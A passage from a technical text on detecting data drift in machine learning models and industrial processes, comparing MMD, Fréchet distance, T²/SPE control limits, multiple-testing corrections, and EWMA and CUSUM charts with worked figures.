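where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS) for IoT* (2026) applies it to customers of machine learning services, comparing new data with the data on which a customer chose the service. It also proves that F is never below the squared distance between the means, so a change in covariance cannot hide a shift in the mean.

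The table shows both distances for one feature that follows a standard normal distribution in the reference data, with σ = 1 and no sampling error.

| Change in the feature | MMD² | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.25 |
| Mean moves by 3 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Mean moves by 10 | 1.15 | 100 |
| Standard deviation doubles | 0.094 | 1 |
| Values become −1 or +1, equally often | 0.044 | 0 |

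The Fréchet distance keeps growing with the size of the shift, while MMD² levels off once the two sets no longer overlap, so the Fréchet distance is a better gauge of how far the features have moved. But it does not detect the change in the last row, where the shape of the distribution changes completely while the mean and variance stay the same.

MMD and the Fréchet distance also differ in how much computation they need. Exact MMD compares every pair of points, which is about 18 million pairs for 5,000 reference points and a window of 1,000, and a permutation test adds more work. Rabanser and colleagues stopped their MMD tests at 1,000 new images for this reason. The Fréchet distance needs only the reference mean and covariance, so its computation does not grow with the amount of reference data. *AutoSciDACT* (2025), which presents a method of searching scientific data for unexpected signals,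 describes MMD as more sensitive to subtle differences and the Fréchet distance as robust in high dimensions. MMD suits windows of a few hundred inputs whose features may change in any way, and the Fréchet distance suits large streams.

*Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) greatly reduces the computation needed for MMD by approximating the kernel with 500 random features, so that computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. On synthetic embeddings with 768 dimensions and 500 inputs per set, the approximate and exact versions reached the same decision in all three scenarios tested. However, the approximate values were too high, so the two versions need different limits.

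It is less clear that one test on all features together beats a separate test on each. Rabanser and colleagues expected it to, but their best method tested each of the classifier's output probabilities separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To allow for running K tests, they divided the significance threshold for each by K. This method detected 47% of the simulated shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. The joint test, MMD, did best on the features of an autoencoder with random, untrained weights, where it detected 43% from 100 images and 61% from 1,000. With a trained autoencoder, it detected 38% and 59%.

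In *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024) later compared DriftLens, their method based on the Fréchet distance, with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, MMD and two other tests. DriftLens was the best detector in 15 of 17 cases covering text, images and audio. It took at most 0.2 seconds per check and was at least five times faster than the others. It also computes a separate distance for each predicted class. In one example with news articles, the class "World" had shifted most by this measure and "Sports" hardly at all.

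The comparison somewhat favours DriftLens. The other tests used samples of 5,000 reference inputs to limit computation, while DriftLens used the full training set, which had 59,480 articles in one of the news cases. In most cases the simulated shift was a class absent from the network's training data, which is a far larger change than gradual wear.

### Choosing the layer, the dimensions and the window

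Most of these systems use the last hidden layer because, as Zha and colleagues explain, only one linear layer separates it from the prediction, so the two tend to change together. Earlier layers keep more detail about the raw input, including noise that later layers remove, so their charts respond to a larger number of harmless changes. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) trains a small separate network on labelled reference data and monitors its features. This also works when the deployed model has no suitable layer of its own.

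The window size limits the number of features. A covariance matrix of d features needs more than d inputs to have full rank, and without full rank it cannot be inverted to compute a Mahalanobis distance. Greco and colleagues found that a rank-deficient matrix can also produce complex numbers in the Fréchet formula. They therefore run PCA on the reference features, usually keep 150 components, and apply the same PCA to every new window. For the separate distances per class, they suggest at most as many components as the window has inputs per class, so a window of 1,000 inputs spread evenly over ten classes allows 100 components.

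This amounts to a T² chart without its SPE chart. If an unfamiliar input changes the features only in directions that PCA discards, the Fréchet distance stays the same. Also charting the average squared length of the discarded part can detect these changes with little extra computation.

Even a full-rank covariance matrix can be unreliable, because estimates from few inputs make some variances far too small. In the earlier example, a component with a variance of 0.0001 added 25 to T² after a deviation of only 0.05. Shrinkage is the standard fix:

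Σ′ = (1 − a)Σ + a · v · I

where v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix and a is a small weight. If v = 1 and a = 0.01, the tiny variance becomes 0.0101 and the same deviation adds only 0.25. If a is too large, the distance loses the correlations and turns into a plain Euclidean one.

Classes can also share one covariance matrix. With 768 features, a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred inputs per class. Subtracting each input's class mean and pooling the results across classes gives a much steadier estimate, provided the clusters have similar shapes.

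Larger windows can detect smaller shifts but take longer to fill. An image service may receive 1,000 inputs in a minute, while a soft sensor with hourly inputs needs about six weeks to collect as many. Consecutive readings from a plant are also correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent readings. If the correlation between successive readings is 0.9, the mean of 100 of them is about as uncertain as the mean of five independent ones. An ordinary permutation test does not account for this correlation, so it raises too many alarms.

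A limit is valid only for the window size used to set it. With 150 independent features of variance 1 and a window of 1,000 inputs from exactly the reference distribution, the Fréchet distance still averages about 6, only because a limited sample gives an imperfect mean and covariance. With 500 inputs it averages about 12, so a limit set for the larger window would raise an alarm at nearly every smaller one. Greco and colleagues avoid this by computing the distance for 10,000 random windows of the size used in operation, drawn from data without drift, and setting the limit at the 99th percentile. For plant data, windows of consecutive readings are better than randomly drawn readings because they keep the dependence between readings.

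The choice of reference window affects which changes a monitor can detect. Wan, Liang and Yoon (2024), in *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy*, compare each stretch of data with the one just before it. This suits abrupt changes but can miss slow wear. If a feature moves by 0.05 standard deviations per window, neighbouring windows look alike, but after 20 windows the feature has moved a full standard deviation. Castellani and colleagues add every input that raises no flag to their reference statistics, which carries a similar risk. The sintering soft sensor replaces its reference window only after the network has been updated, so it always measures distance from the data the current network was last fitted to.

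### What the features leave out

A network's internal features may barely respond to a change in an input that did not help it predict during the fitting period. Suppose a control valve compensates for the temperature of a plant's coolant as long as the coolant stays below 25 °C, as it did throughout the fitting period. Quality did not depend on coolant temperature then, so the network learned to ignore it. In a hot summer the coolant reaches 30 °C, the valve is already fully open, and quality falls. The predictions become wrong, but the features barely change. A chart of the raw inputs would show the rise in coolant temperature.

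Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any mapping from many inputs to a few features gives some different inputs the same features, so a shift can leave the features unchanged. They guess that such shifts are rare unless somebody designs them. In the coolant example, however, the shift happens without anyone designing it, when the plant reaches a limit for the first time.

Castellani and colleagues treat the same property as an advantage, since a detector that ignores irrelevant inputs raises fewer pointless alarms. They tested this by corrupting either the most or the least informative quarter of the inputs in eight of their nine datasets. But they ranked the inputs by how informative they were in the original data, so these tests could not include an input that becomes important later.

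Features can also respond to harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and ran it on photographs from the remaining angles. Their tests for shift detected the change, although the classifier was just as accurate as before. The tests also detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant slightly differently.

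One response is to train the latent variables for the monitoring task itself. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for physical systems such as a pendulum, where the inputs are starting conditions and disturbances. A system counts as safe if at most a set share of its runs (5% or 10%) exceeds a limit such as a maximum swing. An encoder learns latent variables from reference runs, and a second network rebuilds each run from them. The training loss penalizes errors more heavily when they understate a violation, and another term spreads the latent variables evenly between 0 and 1. In operation only the inputs are known, and the test raises an alarm if their latent variables lie too far from those of a reference mixture of safe and unsafe runs.

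They compared this with a test on the raw inputs, a classifier that predicts violations, and latent variables trained only to reconstruct the runs. Each cell gives the false alarm rate (the target was 10%), then the share of unsafe shifts missed.

| Method | Spring | Pendulum | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 100% / 47% | 100% / 0% | 1% / 18% |
| Classifier | 17% / 0% | 83% / 56% | 100% / 0% |
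| Rebuilding only | 100% / 54% | 0% / 100% | 11% / 0% |
| *Learning to Test* | 14% / 0% | 13% / 2% | 10% / 1% |

Every other method failed badly on at least one system, but latent variables trained only to reconstruct the runs did just as well on the simulated power grid.

The method's guarantee relies on the strong assumption that the shift changes only the proportions of safe and unsafe runs, not the distribution of latent variables within each group. The power grid test met this condition by construction, because the researchers changed only the share of unstable runs. Calibration also requires reference examples of violations, which a well-run plant may not have. Zheng and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They construct two systems that produce identical reference data, but under the same new inputs, one stays within the tolerated share of violations and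 the other exceeds it.

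## Setting alarm limits and counting false alarms

The two-sensor example used control limits of 6.63 for T² and 0.663 for SPE. When nothing has changed, each statistic exceeds its limit in 1% of readings. This 1% is the false alarm rate, α, which the engineer chooses. To find the limit for a chosen α, the engineer needs to know how the statistic varies under normal conditions. Engineers can calculate this from formulas, which hold only if the data meet certain assumptions, or estimate it directly from the reference data.

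### Limits from formulas

If a latent variable follows a bell curve with variance λ, then t²/λ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. T² is the sum of A such terms, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with A degrees of freedom. The 99% point of this distribution is 6.63 for one component and 23.2 for ten.

These values are exact only when the engineer knows the true means and variances. In practice they are estimates from n reference readings, and errors in the estimates make T² larger for new readings. MacGregor and Kourti allow for this with the F distribution, which describes ratios of variance estimates:

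T² limit = A(n² − 1) / (n(n − A)) · F(A, n − A)

Here F(A, n − A) is the value that such a ratio, with A and n − A degrees of freedom, exceeds with probability α. The formula requires inputs that follow a multivariate normal distribution, as *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) notes. It gives these 99% limits:

| Reference readings | One component | Ten components |
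|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.33 | 35.0 |
| 100 | 6.97 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 6.70 | 24.0 |
| Unlimited (chi-squared) | 6.63 | 23.2 |

The correction hardly matters with one component, but with ten components and 50 readings, the chi-squared limit of 23.2 would give false alarms on about 8% of new readings instead of 1%.

Because SPE does not divide by variances, its exact distribution has no simple formula. The usual approximation, which Jackson and Mudholkar published in 1979, relies on the fact that a suitable power of SPE follows a bell curve quite closely. *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) gives it as

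SPE limit = θ₁ · [c√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁ + 1 + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h₀)

where θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the sums of the discarded eigenvalues, their squares and their cubes, h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²), and c is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (2.33 for 1%).

The two-sensor model discards one component, with an eigenvalue of 0.1. This gives θ₁ = 0.1, θ₂ = 0.01, θ₃ = 0.001 and h₀ = 1/3, and an approximate limit of 0.659. With a single discarded component, SPE is 0.1 times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, so the exact limit is 0.1 × 6.63 = 0.663. The approximation is off by less than 1%.

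A simpler approximation needs only the mean m and variance v of SPE over the reference data. It treats SPE as a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom multiplied by a constant g, and picks g and h so that the mean and variance match:

SPE limit = g · χ²(h), with g = v/(2m) and h = 2m²/v

*Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* uses this version. JMP (2021) uses it for PLS models and the Jackson–Mudholkar limit for PCA models. For the two sensors, m = 0.1 and v = 0.02, so g = 0.1, h = 1 and the limit is again 0.663.

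The matching makes this limit sensitive to bad reference data. For example, one faulty reading with an SPE of 10 in a reference set of 1,000 would raise the variance from 0.02 to about 0.12 and the limit from 0.66 to about 1.7. The 99th percentile of the same 1,000 values would barely change.

### Limits from the reference data

To set an empirical limit, the engineer computes the statistic for every reference reading, sorts the values, and takes the one that a fraction α of them exceed. This method does not assume a normal distribution, but it needs many readings. With 1,000 readings, ten values lie above the 99th percentile, but the 99.9th percentile depends on only the largest or second-largest value.

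For independent readings, setting a 1% limit at the tenth-largest of 1,000 values gives a true false alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. Setting a 0.1% limit at the largest value gives a range of 0.0025% to 0.37%. Two engineers who set the 0.1% limit this way on the same process could therefore average one false alarm every 40,000 checks and one every 270, respectively.

A kernel density estimate smooths the sorted values. It replaces each reference value sᵢ with a small bell curve of width b and sets the limit L where the curves together leave a share α above it:

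(1/n) · Σ Φ((L − sᵢ)/b) = 1 − α

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Monitoring multimode processes* sets the limits of both charts this way at 99%, and *Structural Health Monitoring with Functional Data* (2024) does the same with values from undamaged structures.

Smoothing makes a limit more stable when several reference values lie near it, but it can't provide information about a tail that the reference data never reached. Suppose an engineer wants a 0.1% limit from 100 values, and the largest is well clear of the rest. The equation then puts the limit 1.28b above the largest value, so the limit depends largely on the choice of b. T² and SPE also have long upper tails, and a width that suits the crowded low values is usually too narrow for the sparse high ones.

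A gap between a theoretical limit and an empirical percentile can show that the reference data don't follow a bell curve. Vyas and Mercangöz fitted PCA with 23 components to 3,040 readings from their simulated acetone plant. The theoretical 99% limits were 42.1 for T² and 4.78 for SPE, while the empirical percentiles were 67.9 and 5.07. They used the larger value for each chart. If the data had followed a bell curve, T² would exceed 67.9 only about three times in a million readings, yet 1% of the reference readings did. The reference data included disturbances and runs at 70% and 85% throughput, and pooling such conditions produces this kind of heavy tail. The higher limit prevents many false alarms, but T² must now rise 61% above the theoretical limit to trigger an alarm when a fault occurs.

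### From a false alarm rate to a workload

If checks are independent and nothing has changed, the average run length (the mean number of checks until a false alarm) is 1/α, where α is the probability of a false alarm on each check. At the conventional α of 0.27%, it is 370 checks. A chart updated every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so it raises 288 × 0.0027 = 0.78 false alarms a day on average.

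Two independent charts with the same rate raise at least one alarm on 1 − 0.9973² = 0.54% of checks. This halves the average run length to 185 checks and produces about 1.6 false alarms a day. If each takes half an hour to investigate, a T² chart and an SPE chart for one model require about 47 minutes of work a day. Twenty models require nearly 16 hours a day.

Run lengths also vary widely around their average. With an average run length of 370, 24% of charts raise a false alarm within their first 100 checks, and half do so within 256. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) therefore sets limits by the chance of any false alarm during a typical period of operation. Dividing the number of checks in that period by this chance gives roughly the average run length, so a 1% chance over 100 checks corresponds to an average of about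 10,000.

It makes more sense to set alarm limits from the number of false alarms staff can handle than from a conventional percentage. If they will accept one a month from a pair of charts, each chart can raise one every 60 days. With checks every five minutes, that is one in 17,280 checks, or 0.0058%. To set that limit from an empirical percentile with ten values beyond it, the engineer would need 600 days of readings from an unchanged plant. Hourly checks would need just as many days, because the percentile would be less extreme but readings would arrive one-twelfth as often. The engineer has to trust a formula for the tail or use a rule that combines several checks, such as requiring consecutive exceedances, so that each check can have a lower limit.

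### Reused and scarce reference data

These calculations depend on the true false alarm rate matching the intended one, but it's usually higher. A common reason is that the same data was used to fit the model and set its limits. PCA's mean, directions and variances are chosen to suit the reference readings, so those readings fit the model better than new ones do. For T², JMP uses a Beta distribution for the data used to fit the model and an F distribution for new data.

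With 50 reference readings and ten components, the 99% point of T² is about 20 for the readings used to fit the model and 35 for new ones. A limit of 20 would therefore cause false alarms on about 14% of new readings. SPE limits set from the reference data are also too low, because PCA picks the components that leave the smallest residuals on those data.

The remedy is to set the limits with reference data held back from fitting. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* splits a ferry's records of 144 normal voyages, using 104 to fit the model and 40 to set the limits. *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* uses 1,000 simulated cases for fitting and 3,000 for the limits. Plant readings should be split by period, because a held-out reading taken a minute after one used for fitting adds little new information.

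Splitting the readings between fitting the model and setting the limits leaves fewer for each. Forty voyages contain only one value beyond the 97.5th percentile, which is the limit each chart would need for a combined false alarm rate of 5%. If all the readings are needed for both, the engineer can simulate the effect of fitting error. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* draws an artificial reference set from the estimated distribution, refits the components to it, runs the charts on further artificial data and counts the false alarms. It repeats this many times and adjusts the limit until the count matches the target. Because each repetition refits the components, the limit accounts for fitting error.

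The estimated components can have large errors even with plenty of data if two eigenvalues are close together. With 200 readings, the main direction of the two-sensor model, whose eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, is uncertain by about one degree. With eigenvalues of 2 and 1.8, the same approximation gives nearly 40 degrees.

A correct formula for the alarm limit gives the intended false alarm rate only on average over all the reference sets an engineer might have collected. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) stresses that a plant must rely on the one set it has. For example, with one component and 50 readings, the F limit of 7.33 should give an average run length of about 100 checks. If the estimated variance is too low, T² is too high for every later reading. Error in the variance estimate alone reduces the average run length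 to 53 checks or fewer in one reference set out of ten, and raises it to 430 or more in another one out of ten. The review suggests stating a minimum run length and the share of possible reference sets that may fall short of it.

Two simulation studies recommend at least 100 reference samples. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) found that, for a chart of a process's variance, very early false alarms become more likely as the reference set shrinks. It widens the limits until, for example, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 checks is 25%, but this also slows detection. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) aimed for an average of 30 checks in short production runs and got between 24 and 31 with 25 samples. Both studies cover charts of only one or two measured quantities, but the table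 above shows that a T² chart with ten components needs more than 100 readings for the chi-squared limit to be adequate.

### Data that break the formulas

PCA makes the assumption of a normal distribution more reasonable, because a weighted sum of many inputs tends towards normal even if the inputs aren't. Other latent variables lack this advantage. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) compared several methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a standard test. The quantities it charted were close to normal with PCA, but not with two methods that build latent variables by keeping neighbouring readings close together. Neural network features aren't guaranteed to be normal either, so an empirical limit is the safer default for them.

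Dependence between successive readings is harder to deal with, because it spoils empirical limits as well as formulas. Its effect depends on what the chart plots. Charts of single readings can raise too few alarms, as in the simulation by Mu and Venkatasubramanian. A chart of averages usually raises too many. For n successive readings with variance σ² and correlation ρₖ between readings k steps apart, the variance of the average is

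(σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n)ρₖ], summed over k from 1 to n − 1

and ignoring the dependence means leaving out the bracket.

Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart*, studied T² charts of such averages. In one case, with three measured quantities, samples of three successive readings, and a correlation of 0.7 from one reading to the next, the bracketed term is 2.26. A limit of 14.15 is meant to give an average run length of 370, but it gives about 10 if the engineer leaves that term out.

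Putting the bracket back restores the run length of 370, but the chart then detects changes more slowly, because correlated readings carry less information and no choice of limit can make up for that. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues found that when all three quantities shift by one standard deviation of the unpredictable part of a reading, the chart needs 3.1 samples on average to detect the shift if readings are independent and 35.8 if their correlation is 0.7.

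The main alternative is to fit a time-series model that forecasts each reading from earlier ones and to chart the forecast errors, which are nearly independent if the model is good. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues found that charting the original averages with the corrected variance consistently detected shifts sooner. One reason is that the forecasts adapt to the shift. With a correlation of 0.7, the first forecast error after a lasting shift contains the whole shift, and every later error contains only 30% of it. They assumed known parameters and samples that are independent of each other. Independence is a reasonable assumption for samples taken hours apart but not for a sensor that reports every few seconds.

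The block bootstrap lets the engineer set an alarm limit without choosing a time-series model. The engineer cuts the reference data into blocks of consecutive readings, draws blocks at random and joins them into long artificial records, which keep the dependence between readings except at the joins. The engineer then applies the chart to each record, and if false alarms come too early, raises the limit and tries again. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) sets its limits with such a search. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) notes that theory favours overlapping blocks of constant length because they make the result less variable.

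Limits from a block bootstrap can give too many false alarms if the blocks are too short to reproduce the correlation in the data. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* tested several charts on the Tennessee Eastman process, fitting them to 500 normal readings taken three minutes apart. Each reading had 52 variables, and adding the five previous readings as inputs made 312. Each chart was meant to have at most a 1% chance of any false alarm over 155 checks. Ordinary T² and SPE charts with the chi-squared and Jackson–Mudholkar limits had an 18.2% chance. With block bootstrap limits, four other charts had rates between 0% and 0.8%, but a chart of the 20 components with the largest variance had a rate of 15.6%, because these components stay correlated over long periods that short blocks cannot reproduce.

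The 18.2% has several causes, including dependence, non-normal data and the attempt to estimate 312 inputs from 500 readings, and we can't tell from it how much each contributes. It is still a reason to compare detectors at equal false alarm rates. The ordinary charts were slower than the paper's own method on 13 of 20 faults. With more accurate limits, set using a very large validation set, the charts were slower on 15.

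### Many charts at once

An engineer who charts 60 inputs separately instead of monitoring latent variables, with a 0.27% false alarm rate for each input, will see at least one false alarm on about 15% of checks if the inputs are independent. With a check every five minutes, that's a false alarm about every half hour. Under the same assumptions, testing each of BERT's 768 features would raise a false alarm on about 87% of checks.

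The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, the division by the number of tests that Rabanser and colleagues used. It keeps all the charts together within the intended overall rate, whether or not they are independent. For independent charts the Šidák correction is exact. With K charts and an overall rate α, it gives each chart a rate of

1 − (1 − α)^(1/K)

For two charts and an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, Bonferroni gives each chart a rate of 0.5% and Šidák gives 0.501%, so the choice hardly matters. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Isolated and Persistent Defects in Complex Geometrical Shapes* (2023) uses two pairs of T² and SPE charts, and applies Bonferroni across the pairs, which may be correlated, and Šidák within each pair.

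Correction makes the charts less sensitive. For the two sensors, setting an overall false-alarm rate of 1% raises the limits from 6.63 and 0.663 to 7.88 and 0.788, and all the alarms in the earlier example remain. If the plant instead runs twenty such models, with forty charts, and wants an overall rate of 1% across all of them, the limits become 13.4 and 1.34, and the reading (3, 3), with a T² of 9.47, no longer raises an alarm. Summarising 60 inputs in one T² and one SPE chart therefore helps even without considering the correlations, because it leaves fewer tests to correct for.

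If charts tend to alarm together, Bonferroni limits are higher than necessary. In *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models*, Forcina, Lepore and Paynabar (2026) avoid this by tuning their two limits together. They chart the coefficients of a regression between curves, such as those from engine sensors, and update the coefficients with every new case. In their simulations they fit the model to 500 normal cases and hold back 1,000 more, from which they draw 200 random sequences of 500 cases. Both limits start at the highest value observed, and a search algorithm adjusts them until together they give the intended average run length.

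Some sequences end without an alarm, and Forcina and colleagues keep these in the estimate as incomplete run lengths. Suppose 100 sequences raise an alarm after 220 checks on average and the other 100 run for 500 checks without one. Ignoring the sequences without alarms would give an average run length of 220. Dividing all 72,000 checks by the 100 alarms gives 720, which is the right estimate when each check has the same chance of a false alarm. Drawing cases at random removes any dependence between them, so this procedure suits separate engine cycles better than consecutive readings from a plant.

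### Five drift detectors over thirty days

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms for five detectors that teams commonly use to monitor machine learning models. The data were about 30,000 census records with 14 columns. On each of 30 simulated days, every detector compared a random batch of records with a fixed reference set from the same data, so any alarm was false. In a separate test, Singh gradually raised the recorded ages by a total of 5 to 20 years over ten days and counted the days with an alarm. All results are averages over five runs.

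The population stability index (PSI) divides each column into bins and compares the share of records in each bin. If a bin holds a share p of the reference records and q of the new ones, then

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p), summed over the bins

Singh used ten bins and the customary alarm threshold of 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and MMD work as described earlier. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates the squared difference between two distributions. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from reference records and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds too often.

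| Detector | False alarm days of 30, batches of 50 | False alarm days of 30, batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

PSI also raised an alarm on 29 days with batches of 100 and on 12.2 days with batches of 150. Most of these alarms result from using the same threshold for every batch size. With ten bins and a large reference set, random sampling alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n records. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the threshold, so with 14 columns at least one will nearly always exceed it. For 200 records it is 0.045. Setting the threshold by resampling normal batches of the size used in operation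 would remove the problem, as Greco and colleagues did for the Fréchet distance.

MMD rarely raised a false alarm, but it also missed the shift at every size. Singh attributes the misses to the default kernel settings, but the inputs are a likely reason too. Singh lists no scaling step, and this dataset has a column of census weights in the hundreds of thousands. Next to differences of that size, a 20-year age gap hardly changes the distance between two records. The result is therefore weak evidence of how MMD would perform on standardised inputs or on a network's features.

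The detailed results in Singh don't support the paper's claim that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms. The false alarm counts are identical with and without the correction at every batch size, and the corrected threshold is given as 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. The uncorrected counts are also suspiciously low. Fourteen independent tests at 5% would raise an alarm on about 15 days of 30, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did so on at most 0.4 days. Perhaps the software had already applied a correction by default.

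The PSI result is the most reliable part of the study, since simple arithmetic predicts constant alarms at the smallest batch size. The detection rates are harder to generalise because they come from one table of data with a shift in a single column, and all the detectors used raw inputs instead of latent variables. Singh also drew every batch at random, which removes the dependence between readings that causes many false alarms in plants.

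## Combining evidence over time

A Shewhart chart compares each reading with its limits and ignores earlier readings. Suppose the mean of a latent variable rises by one standard deviation and stays there. With limits three standard deviations from the old mean, each new reading has a 2.3% chance of causing an alarm, so the chart takes 44 checks on average to detect the change. By then, about 37 of the 44 readings lie above the old mean, compared with the 22 expected without a shift. Few of these readings are unusual individually, but together they are strong evidence that the mean has risen.

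### Moving averages

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines each new reading x with the previous average z:

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁

The starting value z₀ is the reference mean, and the weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the newest reading counts for 10%, the one before it for 9%, the next for 8.1%, and so on. If readings are independent with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the average settles at

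σ · √(λ/(2 − λ))

as Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derives. For λ = 0.1 this is 0.23σ, so a shift of one standard deviation of a single reading equals 4.4 standard deviations of the average.

After n checks, the EWMA has covered only 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the shift. With limits at three of its own standard deviations, or 0.69σ, it needs about 11 checks to reach them. The run-length table in *EWMACHART Statement*, a manual for the SAS statistics package, gives an average of 11.4 checks to detect the shift and one false alarm every 842 checks. The chart of single readings takes 44 checks and raises a false alarm every 370, so the EWMA detects the shift sooner and raises fewer false alarms.

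A small EWMA weight λ suits small shifts, and *Covariate-Adjusted Functional Data Analysis for Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for them. According to SAS, an EWMA has the same long-run control limits as a plain average of the last 2/λ − 1 readings, which is 19 readings for λ = 0.1. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) compared three weights for a shift of half a standard deviation and found that 0.152 gave the shortest delay, while 0.25 was relatively slow. The paper also tested a more elaborate average with an extra tuning parameter and concluded that engineers should prefer the plain EWMA.

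An EWMA also has inertia. If the average is at its lower limit when the mean rises, it has twice as far to move to reach the upper limit as it would from the center, and needs about 16 checks instead of 11. Published run lengths usually assume a known state at the time of the change, typically that the chart has just started. *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (2018) notes that some users keep to charts of single readings because they fear inertia.

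### Averaging latent variables and residuals

The multivariate version (MEWMA), which Lowry and colleagues proposed in 1992, averages all the latent variables at once. Divide each by its reference standard deviation and collect them in a vector X. Then

Zᵢ = λXᵢ + (1 − λ)Zᵢ₋₁

T² = (2 − λ)/λ · ‖Zᵢ‖²

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary T² chart. In the two-sensor example, the reading (1, 1) had a T² of 1.05, far below the limit of 6.63. If the plant settles around that reading, ‖Z‖² approaches 1.05. With λ = 0.1, the factor in front is 19, so the MEWMA's T² rises to about 20. The same recursion works on other vectors, including gradients of the model's loss, which a later section covers.

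Input residuals can be combined over time by averaging the SPE values or by averaging the residual vector before squaring it. Suppose the two sensors develop a constant offset equal to half the normal standard deviation of their disagreement. With λ = 0.1, the averaged SPE rises by 0.8 of its standard deviations and the averaged residual by 2.2 of its own. Averaging the residual vector is therefore better for detecting a small constant offset, but the averaged SPE also rises when the residuals become more scattered without any offset.

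Autocorrelation increases the variance of an EWMA, as it does for a plain average. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.7 that decays geometrically with lag, the standard deviation for λ = 0.1 is 2.1 times the value given by the formula for independent readings, so limits intended to be at three sigma are actually at 1.4 sigma. For this reason, *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026), which monitors structures for damage, sets its MEWMA limit with a block bootstrap, averaging the run length over 100,000 artificial records.

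### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up deviations instead of averaging them. Let y be a reading in standard deviations from the reference mean. The chart uses one sum for increases and one for decreases:

C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

A CUSUM chart keeps two running sums, one for upward shifts (C⁺) and one for downward shifts. It subtracts a constant k from each sum at every check and raises an alarm when either sum exceeds h. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5, in standard deviations. With no change, subtracting k lowers each sum by 0.5 per check on average until it reaches zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, C⁺ gains 0.5 per check on average and reaches 5 after about ten checks. To detect a shift of δ standard deviations, the engineer sets k = δ/2. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical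 Process Control*, states that this gives the shortest delay for that shift among all charts with the same average run length under no change.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives these average numbers of checks until an alarm:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single readings | EWMA, λ = 0.4 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
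| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 58 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The choice between an EWMA and a CUSUM hardly matters here. Testing each reading on its own, as a Shewhart chart does, is competitive only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more, and many engineers run one alongside a CUSUM to catch those shifts.

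A CUSUM can also start at h/2 instead of zero. This head start cuts the delay for a one-sigma shift from 10.4 checks to 6.4 if the shift is present from the start. When nothing has changed, the average run length falls only from 465 checks to 430. The head start is useful after a repair or a model update, when the engineer wants to know quickly whether the fix worked.

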